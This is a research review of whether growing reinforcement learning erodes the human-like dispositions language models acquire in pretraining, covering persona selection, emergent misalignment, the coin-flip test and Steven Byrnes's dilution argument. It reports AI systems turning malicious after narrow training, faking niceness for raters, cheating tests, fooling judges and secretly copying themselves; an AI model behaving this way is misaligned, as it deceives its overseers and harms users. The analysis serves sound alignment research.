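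RL keeps a model close to its base because the model learns from its own attempts. RL also makes failed attempts less likely, which could be another cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions to separate the two. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full RL. A method that used both good and bad examples from outside sources did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning.

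With pass-or-fail rewards and under idealized conditions, RL provably converges to the policy closest to the starting one among all policies that always succeed. In the simplest case, that policy is the base model's distribution of attempts with the failures removed.

The theorem's implications for the alien method depend on why attempts fail. Suppose human-like attempts succeed 80% of the time and alien ones 90%, so the reward gap is again 0.1. If the model can learn to avoid the attempts that fail, it can always succeed with either method, and removing the failures raises the alien method's share only from 1% to 1.1%. But if the human-like method fails unpredictably, the model can't improve it beyond 80%. It can then earn more reward only by switching to the alien method, which becomes dominant with enough updates. So RL can change dispositions little when human-like methods can be perfected,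 but much more on tasks where their success rate has a hard limit.

The theorem also doesn't establish how far the closest successful policy is from the base model. It applies to simple families of policies, and neural networks don't meet its conditions exactly.

Other researchers have confirmed the main comparison but found a looser link between distance and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), RL again moved models less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all the models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger distance did not always mean more forgetting. Each distance estimate used 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the weakness in the correlation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends using distance on the new task to estimate forgetting and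 cites the 96% result. That result comes from the experiment with digits, and the results for language models give less reason for confidence in the method.

Longer training may also do more damage. After 10,400 steps of RL, R1-Zero lost 12 points on an instruction-following test. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little change on a similar test after much smaller runs. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how the relationship behaves at the scale of the leading models.

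These studies mostly measure abilities. A model could keep its scores in coding and general knowledge while its tone, values or willingness to cheat changed. Of the six benchmarks, TruthfulQA came closest to testing character, and it checks whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. The studies are therefore much stronger evidence that pretrained knowledge survives than that pretrained character does.

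### Elicited or new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only elicits those it already had. If it only elicits them, that would limit how far RL can move a model from what it learned from human text. Marks and colleagues cite this view as one reason to expect human-like personas to survive RL.

The usual test gives each model k attempts at each problem and records pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once. If RL only makes known solutions more frequent, the trained model should do better on the first attempt, but the base model should catch up as k grows. For example, a base model might solve one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. If RL makes it solve the first every time and the second never, its average success on a single attempt rises from 26% to 50%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly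 solve the first and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so its expected pass@100 is 93%, while the trained model's stays at 50%.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this pattern, often called sharpening. They found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. The ProRL team reached the opposite conclusion the same year. After unusually long RL on a wide range of tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible if short RL mainly sharpens what a model can already do, and longer, more varied RL also extends it.

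The order of the training stages can also matter. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, researchers tested a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. When they applied RL after fine-tuning the model on worked solutions, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Both measures rose when they applied RL directly to the pretrained model. They suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model how to solve the problems, so RL did little more than make those solutions more frequent.

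Cursor reports that Composer 2's average performance and its best result from several attempts both improved on held-out coding tasks throughout RL. Cursor concludes that RL did more than reweight a fixed set of solutions. This is the most relevant result for heavily RL-trained models, though it comes from the developer and concerns one specialized model.

Neither result proves that an ability is new. If the base model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts, a set of 32 attempts has only about a 3% chance of including it. RL could make that solution common and raise pass@32 substantially while still only eliciting an ability the base model already had. Whether researchers can tell a very rare ability from an absent one depends on how many attempts they can run.

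Another approach measures how much training it takes to produce an ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models but let only a few randomly chosen parameters change. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. That few parameters can't hold a complex new skill, which suggests that the pretrained model already had it.

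*Bits That Count* distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching one by measuring excess description length, an estimate of how many bits of generally useful information a model absorbs from training data. Eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and a few bits from a single example are often enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the theory behind the measure. Applying this measure to large RL runs could show when training begins to teach new abilities more than it elicits existing ones.

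How much reasoning fine-tuning can elicit also depends on the base model. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such traces. Larger models may therefore need less training to reason well because they have already learned more of what reasoning requires during pretraining.

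Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training can teach a model something new. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data, which suggests that later training has trouble adding something truly unfamiliar. But when Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles, the models seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues consider it very poorly understood how far post-training only draws out what a model learned in pretraining.

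Knowing whether RL elicits existing abilities or teaches new ones would not settle what happens to a model's dispositions. Elicitation can only bring out behaviors that the base model can already produce, but that range is very wide. In the worked example, the alien method had a base probability of 1%, so RL that made it dominant would count as pure elicitation. RL could likewise bring out the harmful characters in pretraining text without teaching the model anything new. It could also teach a new ability without changing the model's character, just as a person can learn chess without becoming less honest.

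### Distance as reinforcement learning grows

The best test would be to run RL at increasing amounts of compute and measure the model's distance from its base throughout. A few small-scale studies from 2026 track this distance within a run, and in all of them compute alone predicts it poorly.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) trained looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics, KL divergence from the starting model grew from 0.013 in the first 20 steps to 0.084 in the last 20. In a run on harder problems, the divergence reached only 0.003 and the model did not improve. Four more runs at a lower learning rate lasted between 94 and 421 steps but barely changed the model, with KL divergence staying near 0.0002.

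How far RL moves a model also depends on the task. *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) applied RL to diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in many positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The models stayed especially close to the reference on grade-school mathematics and moved further on Sudoku and competition problems, where success required larger changes. This fits the theory, since a reward can move a model only if better-scoring behavior differs from what the model already does.

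The theory also suggests that, on a fixed set of tasks, a model's distance from its base will not grow in proportion to compute. Once the model uses the best method it can find on nearly every attempt, its rollouts receive nearly equal rewards and the updates shrink. Training on many new kinds of tasks could therefore change a model more than using the same compute for repeated attempts at old ones.

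Developers of the largest models are adding tasks as well as compute, so their models are probably moving further from their bases. Marks and colleagues expect this if post-training continues to scale up massively. But no leading developer appears to have published the distance from base for a series of models with increasing amounts of RL. Cursor's report on Composer 2 discusses how best to estimate KL divergence when two policies are far apart, but its main text does not give Composer 2's distance from its base.

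Even a published series would need careful reading, because most studies measure KL divergence on the training tasks. A large distance on coding problems might reflect only a change in how the model tests its programs, and a small average distance could hide a complete change of behavior in rare situations. If a model always answered one prompt in 10,000 with a response its base would give 1% of the time, and otherwise matched its base, the average KL divergence would be less than 0.0005 nats. To learn whether a pretrained disposition has survived, researchers have to measure it on prompts where it would show.

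## The argument that human-like dispositions persist

A model can behave very differently from its base model and still act like a person, as long as the new behavior is something a person might do. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues developed this idea into a general account of AI assistants called the persona selection model. Their account is the fullest case for expecting human-like dispositions to survive larger amounts of RL.

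### What the account claims

The personas a model learns in pretraining can be based on real people, fictional characters or AI systems. Marks and colleagues argue that once post-training has selected one of them as the Assistant, its traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They do not claim that the idea is original. Andreas (2022) had described language models as models of the agents who write text, and the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) had called them simulators. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2025), had pointed out how little developers specified about the character they wanted models to play.

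On this view, every training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In the strictest version, training works like Bayesian updating:

P(persona | response) ∝ P(persona) × P(response | persona)

This could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and it began to express desires to harm people or take over the world.

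To see how the updating could produce this, suppose a model starts with 79% of its weight on a competent, honest assistant, 20% on a careless one and 1% on a malicious one. Suppose also that they insert an unrequested security hole 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. One example of such code raises the malicious character's share to about 32%, and a second raises it to about 83%.

A critic commenting on the post objected that the account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that became careless but not malicious would also have seemed to confirm the account. In the example, the careless character would keep its lead of 20 to 1 if both characters wrote such code equally often. One of the authors replied that the security holes in the training data were too gratuitous to look like ordinary mistakes. The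 critic's broader point, that successful predictions would be more convincing than explanations after the fact, is harder to answer.

The strict version also implies that the malicious character should have almost all the weight after thousands of examples, but broadly malicious answers remain fairly rare in these models. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

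### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Several features became more active in the misaligned versions. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the model's behavior more misaligned, and suppressing it made the behavior less misaligned. The training that caused the misalignment had apparently strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned in pretraining.

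The same team also used RL, rewarding versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for insecure code or incorrect advice. Before this training, the model's chain of thought often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes named a different character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. Models rewarded for incorrect advice did this on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

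RL can therefore work through personas even when developers reward only answers. But a reward for incorrect advice fits a persona unusually well, because a villain might give such advice. A reward for passing software tests fits both an honest engineer and a cheat, and it favors the cheat only when cheating earns more reward.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later tested four open-weight models and found a similar pattern. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about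 villains and domination.

### Personas before and after post-training

If post-training selects an existing character, the base model should already contain traces of that character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues identified a direction in the internal activity of post-trained models with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing the activity toward the other end made models seem to stop identifying as AI assistants. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

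Lu and colleagues describe a model's position on this axis as "somewhat fragile" because some conversations, including emotional ones, can make it drift away from the Assistant. The base model therefore supplies the character, but post-training doesn't hold the model to it very firmly.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits through the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. For each one, they prompted the model to write text that showed the trait and text that showed its opposite, then calculated:

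persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

Adding this vector to the model's activity should make the trait stronger. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still worked on the fully post-trained model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form. A similarity of 0.3 is far from identical, but it is well above the near-zero similarity expected between two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

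Most of the suppression of evil and sycophancy came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Outcome-reward RL reduced the traits only slightly further. That gives some support to the argument that dispositions persist, but pretraining still took most of OLMo 3's compute. Steering also shows only that a trait remains available, not how often the model displays it without steering.

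Emotions show a similar continuity. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotional content from models' internal activity as accurately before instruction tuning as after it.

Minder and colleagues found that the behavior itself may appear only after pretraining. They added material about desired values from the start of pretraining, but when pretraining ended, their model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap between the models appeared after post-training. This fits an account in which pretraining gives the model a character that post-training brings out.

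*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports a more demanding test. If a post-trained model uses personas from pretraining, its base model should recognize them, even when a reader can't. Amram secretly instructed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to want to harm the user but to act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do with extra change from a cashier, and filters removed any answer that looked harmful or unusual.

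He then had the base model calculate how probable each answer was under two descriptions of the assistant:

score = log P(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

Amram added up the base model's scores for 30 answers at a time. He compared sets from the secretly harmful model with sets from the same model without the instruction, and the secretly harmful model's set got the higher score 94% of the time. When he asked GPT-4.1 and the model that had written the answers to tell the sets apart directly, they did no better than chance.

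This is the kind of advance prediction the critic wanted. However, it comes from one researcher with small models, and the method failed to distinguish secret harm from secret friendship when the models wrote number sequences instead of text. The hidden intention also came from a prompt. The experiment shows that the two models share personas, but not whether they still would after far more RL.

Interpretability evidence may be biased in favor of the account. Marks and colleagues point out that concepts left over from pretraining may be easier to find than those a model learns later, so researchers may mostly be studying the pretrained ones. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions. Even a few new features could matter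 a great deal if they govern important decisions.

### Why more RL might leave personas in place

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that personas will remain the source of a model's agency, meaning its tendency to pursue goals and reason about the consequences of its actions. The first is that post-training mostly elicits abilities the model already has, so the finished model still relies on mechanisms from pretraining, including those for simulating people.

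They expect this reason to weaken as RL grows. Post-training can probably teach some new behavior from scratch, and a massive increase in RL would give it more opportunities to do so. The studies of elicitation support this expectation, since the clearest signs of new abilities came from unusually long and varied RL.

The other reason is that reusing personas is an easy way to earn the reward. To predict what people will write, a model has to learn how different kinds of people pursue different goals, which gives it a general ability to act on whatever goals a character has. Developers then mostly reward behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show in a conversation. Deep learning also probably tends to adapt existing mechanisms, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses.

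RL also starts from the model's own attempts, and its early attempts to pursue goals probably rely on what it learned from people. A non-human way of pursuing goals would have to earn more reward than the human-like one to replace it, however large the RL budget.

Marks and colleagues are less sure how this second reason will change. It could fail if developers train models on work that no persona fits, such as interpreting industrial sensors or genomic data, or running hundreds of factories at once. Most published RL recipes use mathematics, programming and research tasks, which people do and write about. On this argument, ten times more RL on ordinary programming could affect personas less than a smaller amount on entirely unfamiliar tasks.

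Each new pretraining corpus contains more descriptions of earlier AI assistants, so later models can draw on a more detailed idea of what an assistant is like. That might preserve a persona through heavy RL, but the persona could become less human with each generation.

The reuse argument also gives more reason to expect human-like machinery to persist than human-like values. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain corresponding bones but do very different things. RL could similarly keep the machinery a model uses to simulate people while changing the goals this machinery serves. Human-like planning in a finished model would then be weak evidence that the model had kept human-like honesty.

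### Where a model's goals might come from

Even if the Assistant is human-like, something else in the model might also influence its actions. Marks and colleagues use three images to describe a range of possibilities.

In the operating system view, the network runs the Assistant and other characters as a computer runs programs, and only the characters have goals. Post-training may add simple changes, such as a filter against sexual content, but it doesn't give the network goals of its own. If this view is right, developers who understood the Assistant's character would understand nearly everything important about the system's goals.

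In the router view, post-training also builds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to simulate Alice lying, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches to Bob, no persona lies, because Bob doesn't know about the event, but the system still deceives the user.

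The third image is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from fiction that AI researchers often draw wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the network has its own, possibly alien, goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so is useful. It might stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation. RL can create goal-directed behavior without any human personas, as it did in game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, but those programs had no personas to reuse.

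More RL would probably favor the router before the shoggoth, because an outcome reward reinforces any switch between personas that raises the score, and a switching rule takes far less learning than a new mind. Marks and colleagues assume that such a router would stay simple and that its apparent goal would be easy to predict from the training. A commentator suggested that the router might instead become more sophisticated with more post-training, and Marks and colleagues agreed that there are intermediate cases between a simple router and a shoggoth. Enough RL on tasks where no persona helps much would strengthen the case for the shoggoth, while RL on familiar work could leave the operating system view roughly correct.

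### The coin-flip test

Outside conversations, post-trained models usually still behave like base models, though Marks and colleagues found exceptions. When given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably show some sign of them here, so Marks and colleagues count this behavior as evidence against the strongest shoggoth views.

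In one experiment, a user writes that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the AI must do. Heads means calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although nothing in the text made heads more likely.

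The full test paired each of five tasks that Claude preferred with each of five that it tended to avoid, then repeated each pair with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

The result supports studying the persona, because the bias matches the Assistant's preferences, and knowing the character helped predict the model's behavior even where the Assistant wasn't speaking. But a neutral simulator should treat a fair coin as fair, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The network may have acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's, or it may have learned to predict stories in which events go the Assistant's way. The Assistant's traits may also leak into other characters, which would be compatible with the operating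 system view. *the bleeding mind* describes such leakage as systematic and as a way real models differ from the simulator picture.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open-weight models with 400 prompts. The base models were close to 50%. Among post-trained models, the bias toward the harmless outcome generally grew with size, from 54% in Llama 3.1 8B to 79% in Gemma 3 27B. One smaller Gemma model leaned slightly the other way, for unclear reasons.

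Nguyen's most useful result on RL comes from OLMo, whose developers released a checkpoint from every training stage. In the chat version, the probability of the harmless outcome rose from about 55% to 70%, almost entirely during DPO. Outcome-reward RL then produced no further increase in plain text and a small one in the chat format. The reasoning version went through the same stages but never developed a bias toward the harmless outcome. Its DPO data compared the quality of reasoning, whereas the chat version's data compared an assistant's answers to users. So rewarding conduct may spread the Assistant's preferences through the network, while rewarding correct answers may not spread them any further.

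Nguyen also tested models with emergent misalignment. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice reduced the probability of the harmless outcome from 81% to about 55%. In the small Llama model, the same kinds of training reversed the preference. The training examples contained only ordinary user requests, so they gave the model no direct reason to expect harmful requests. The bias seems to follow the Assistant's character, but Nguyen can't tell whether that character carries over to other speakers or the whole network has become more goal-directed.

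Other work suggests that post-training changes how a model treats its own words. A base model learns to predict documents it can't influence, whereas an assistant's output becomes part of its next input. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), co-written by Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the persona selection model, found that post-trained models implicitly recognize their own text and become much more certain about what comes next. It interprets this as a shift from simulating a character toward being one that acts. The character may remain human-like after such a shift, but it becomes less convincing to describe the model as a neutral engine running that character.

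### Experience since 2025 and criticism

Marks and colleagues write that they did not find the account a weaker guide to AI behavior in 2025, even though developers scaled up post-training substantially that year. If a large increase in RL had begun to replace personas with something else, people who work closely with the models might have noticed.

This is an impression from researchers at one developer, who already found the account useful, and they give no measurement that others could repeat. Anthropic also deliberately trains Claude's character, so Claude might have stayed human-like because outcome-reward RL barely affected its persona, or because other training kept repairing it. These explanations lead to different forecasts for a developer that increases only outcome-reward RL. There is little outside evidence either. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that research on outcome-reward RL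 has paid comparatively little attention to how models respond when instructed to adopt a different persona.

Some readers called the account dated, a year or two behind the best thinking about language models. Much of it is old, as its authors acknowledge, although the coin-flip test was new. Age is a weak objection if the idea still predicts behavior. A more serious objection is that the account is incomplete, which Anthropic partly concedes. The company is confident that personas explain an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident about how much they leave out.

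The essay *role playing vs self modelling* argues that the account overlooks what models learn about themselves. In a pure simulator, the Assistant and John F. Kennedy are both roles. But a model playing Kennedy has a Python interpreter and can't telephone his wife, which doesn't fit the role, while a model playing the Assistant encounters the users and files it expects. RL strengthens this difference because the model acts and then sees the results, so over time RL should favor a self-image that fits the model's real situation.

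The same essay accepts that many traits have no correct answer that a model could learn from experience. For example, there was no fact about what Anthropic's model was called before the company chose the name Claude. This suggests that RL will affect dispositions unevenly. It should discourage a model from claiming to wear a blazer, at least where such mistakes reduce its reward, but there is no similar reason for it to remove warmth or a sense of humor. The essay predicts that heavy RL on coding would make it hard to produce a model that still believes it is a president in the 1960s, but nobody appears to have tested this.

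## The argument that more reinforcement learning dilutes them

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks today's language models are mostly as nice as they seem. He doubts that this will last. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he traces their decency to pretraining on human text and argues that this text will shape AI systems less as they become more capable. His argument can be set out in four steps:

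1. Current language models behave decently mainly because they imitate people.
2. RL selects actions for their consequences and has no built-in preference for decent ones.
3. Capability far beyond human examples has to come from RL or some other method that selects by results.
4. As capability grows, imitation therefore explains less of what a model does, and the decency that came with it fades.

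The conclusion also assumes that nothing else will make models decent as imitation loses influence. Researchers can test the claims about imitation and selection on current models, but the claim about capability is partly a forecast about systems that nobody has built.

### Decency from imitation

Pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. The resulting base model continues human text without needing a motive to imitate it. Byrnes thinks nothing like this happens in people, who imitate others only when they want to. If someone you admire takes up skateboarding, you may want to try it, but if someone you despise does, you may want to avoid it.

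Kindness in human text is usually sincere, so a model that imitates it will mostly stay kind when circumstances change. An agent trained only on rewards doesn't start with this advantage. Byrnes imagines someone without social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing gets you ice cream and that nobody minds, but doesn't come to care about the man or about queuing fairly. Byrnes considers this indifference the default for a learning system, so friendliness needs a special explanation.

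One reply is that human text also contains ruthless characters, and experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a little training can bring them out. Byrnes acknowledges that imitation is imperfect, citing the death threats made by an early Microsoft chatbot and the amount of fiction in training data. But if RL rewards ruthlessness, it doesn't have to dilute what a model learned from people, because it can select a villain from the characters in human text. The resulting model would be dangerous but still human-like, and researchers might be able to understand it as a character.

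If decency comes from imitation, changing the pretraining text should change a model's conduct even when post-training stays the same. Tice and colleagues found that documents about misaligned AI make a model more misaligned, which fits this prediction. A model that was pretrained on text with few examples of decent conduct, but was just as decent after the same post-training, would count against Byrnes's view.

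### Selection by results

Byrnes illustrates the effect of post-training with three pie charts. He gives no numbers, but suppose 60% of a base model's behavior is reliably nice, 2% is treacherous (nice only until betrayal is advantageous), and 38% is incoherent or bad-tempered. RL from human feedback removes the incoherent and bad-tempered behavior, but it can't separate reliable niceness from treacherous niceness, because they look the same to raters. The model ends up about 97% reliably nice and 3% treacherous, still a ratio of 30 to 1.

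Outcome-reward RL then selects for success by any available means, and Byrnes expects the treacherous share to grow as developers use it to make models more competent. He expects developers to fix the early training environments that let models succeed by lying and cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can add competence without increasing that share at all. He argues that an AI could probably pursue any goal better by secretly copying itself across the internet and gathering resources.

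But a reward can be unaffected by most dispositions, and in the idealized log-odds calculation, RL doesn't systematically favor either of two dispositions that earn equal rewards. A treacherous model has no advantage in a training environment where it can't cheat or copy itself, and it may even waste effort looking for opportunities. Byrnes's premise therefore requires ruthlessness to earn more reward on enough of the training tasks. Side effects through shared weights could also make a model more or less ruthless.

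Developers can also use RL to train character directly, as OpenAI did with some success in its experiment on beneficial traits. Byrnes objects that the reward in this kind of training depends on what a grader can see, so a model's rule against lying can turn into a rule against getting caught.

A critic replied that sincerity might still earn more reward. If opportunities to cheat are rare and the penalty for getting caught is high, constantly looking for them may lose more than it gains. The critic compared this to pretending to care about friends, which would probably fail in the long run. Byrnes answered that keeping up a pretense is emotionally tiring for most people but not intellectually hard, and that a capable AI without social feelings could work out what its overseers wanted to see and provide it. Neither had experimental evidence on whether sincerity or pretense is easier to learn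 through training.

The claim about selection would be doubtful if a series of models received increasing amounts of outcome-reward RL on carefully built tasks and became no more willing to cheat when they seemed unobserved. Nguyen's test of OLMo gives weak evidence of this, because outcome-reward RL hardly changed the model's preference for harmless outcomes. But OLMo received far less RL than the most heavily trained models. Ordinary good conduct would not persuade Byrnes, because he expects developers to train away the misbehavior they notice.

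### Why he considers present RL a thin layer

Byrnes has described current models as mostly imitative, with a little consequentialism (choosing actions for their expected results) added on top. An interviewer summarized this as a "thin layer". Byrnes doesn't claim that RL already outweighs imitation.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, he gives a partly invented example of a model asked for a difficult mathematical proof. The table shows his guesses for the chance of a correct answer after each stage, and the gain in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

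| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 bits |
| Outcome-reward RL | 30% | 4.9 bits |

By this measure, pretraining supplies about 95% of the total gain. Byrnes's headline figure is 99%, which he also offers as a rough guess. He has since cited work suggesting that when an RL-trained model finds a solution on its first attempt, the base model can usually find it within a thousand attempts. That would make RL's contribution about ten bits.

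The amount of compute spent on RL doesn't measure how much RL changes a model, and Byrnes thinks RL changes the weights relatively little for the compute it uses. His argument depends on whether RL has made the effects of pretraining irrelevant. He gives no ratio of RL to pretraining compute at which this would happen, and even five times as much compute for RL as for pretraining wouldn't establish that it had.

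The number of bits is also a poor guide to a model's character, because the about eight bits that RL supplies in this example would be enough to make a rare deceptive habit dominant. The thin-layer picture therefore gives more reason to think that a model's abilities come from pretraining than that its honesty will survive RL.

### Capability beyond human examples

Byrnes forecasts that RL will outweigh imitation within language models if developers push them far enough beyond human examples. He separately forecasts that a different kind of AI, which he calls "brain-like AGI", will replace language models. Such a system would learn and plan by the same basic methods as the human brain. It could observe people, but it would have no pretraining stage that turned those observations directly into behavior.

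In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be callous unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. He thinks ASI is more likely to come from brain-like systems than from language models. Only his forecast about language models bears on whether more RL dilutes pretrained dispositions, because a brain-like system without pretraining has none to lose. Much of his pessimism comes from the brain-like forecast, so his overall pessimism shouldn't be read as equal confidence that RL will dilute the character of language models.

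Both forecasts rely on Byrnes's claim that only two known methods could produce very impressive behavior in AI. A system can imitate someone who already knows what to do, or it can search for actions that lead to a desired result. Humans had nobody more advanced to imitate when they invented science and industry, so he attributes those achievements to the brain's ability to plan and learn from rewards. He expects companies to want AI systems that can do the same.

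When a commenter asked Byrnes for the argument that there are only two methods, he said that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable summary of current research, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

Another objection was that a good enough imitator of people would also imitate how they invent things. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory. But in his view, it can't imitate how Joe learned in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has studied. This claim would be wrong if a model trained almost entirely by imitation developed a new field and kept building on its own discoveries.

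Even if Byrnes is right that new capabilities have to come from RL, they could still build on human-like agency (the reuse argument). RL could then make a human-like agent much more capable without replacing it. Byrnes's premise is about where the capabilities come from and leaves open what form they take inside the network.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but still doubts that personas will make superintelligent AI safe. A base model has seen no real examples of superintelligent AI. If developers use RL to make it superintelligent, it will have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude would behave, and the result may differ from what people would want on reflection. A persona could therefore survive RL and still be a poor guide to what the system will do. This objection matters less for models whose work still resembles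 what people do, since they have seen more relevant human examples.

### Continual learning and its ground truth

Byrnes's most detailed case for dilution concerns continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. To match what humanity has done, the models would have to create new sciences and then build further sciences on those.

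Byrnes doubts that they could do this by keeping notes. A model trained before anyone had invented linear algebra would have to work with matrices, eigenvectors and dozens of related ideas that appeared only in the text it was reading. He thinks it would need to learn them through changes to its weights, which would require some rule for choosing which new ideas to train on.

Training the model on everything it writes wouldn't help. With enough faithful samples, the model that best predicts them is the one that wrote them, so it would learn nothing. If it trained only on what seemed right to it, it would also learn its own mistakes and build on them. Byrnes concludes that the process needs some ground truth, such as whether an idea leads to good results. That ground truth then acts as an objective that determines what enters the weights in every cycle, until nearly all of the model's training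 comes from it and little of the niceness from pretraining remains.

If each cycle added new material equal to 10% of everything the model had trained on so far, human text would fall to half of the total after about seven cycles and to a tenth after 24. But if developers reserved 5% of the new material for character training, that share would never fall below 5%. One of Byrnes's critics made this point without the numbers, and added that a model might judge new experiences by its existing values, as people often do.

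Byrnes replied that today's character training depends on human text. It works because a model has learned that someone who promises to be honest will usually be honest afterward. If people had always lied after making that promise, the same training would produce a model that lies. As the weights move away from their pretrained state, he sees less reason to expect character training to work. A separate model with fixed weights could judge the behavior instead, but he expects strong training to teach the trained model to fool the judge and weak training to have too little effect.

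His reply is more convincing for a model sealed off from people than for a working assistant. An assistant's daily work with people requires a concept of what they mean by honesty, which is a reason to expect the model to keep that concept. It could still have the concept without acting on it.

Byrnes doesn't believe that language models can learn in this open-ended way, and his critics haven't fully described a system that would, so they disagree about something no one has built. If someone does build it, a useful measure would be the share of its training that must go to character training to keep its conduct the same. The dilution argument would be stronger if that share had to keep growing over many cycles, and weaker if it held steady.

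### Silver and Sutton's reward scheme

In their forecast of an era of experience, Silver and Sutton expect users' feedback to keep the reward function on course. Byrnes considers their description vague but interprets it as two learning systems, one inside the other. The main agent receives a reward calculated from measurements of the world, such as a user's body mass index or a company's profits. A smaller system adjusts how much each measurement counts, based on whether the user approves. With 100 measurements m and adjustable weights w, the reward might be:

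reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₁₀₀m₁₀₀

The user's feedback can change the weights, but Byrnes argues that a powerful agent would be dangerous under every possible setting. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness might earn the most reward by forcing him to exercise forever. If the designers subtract points for signs of distress, the agent has a reason to suppress those signs. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

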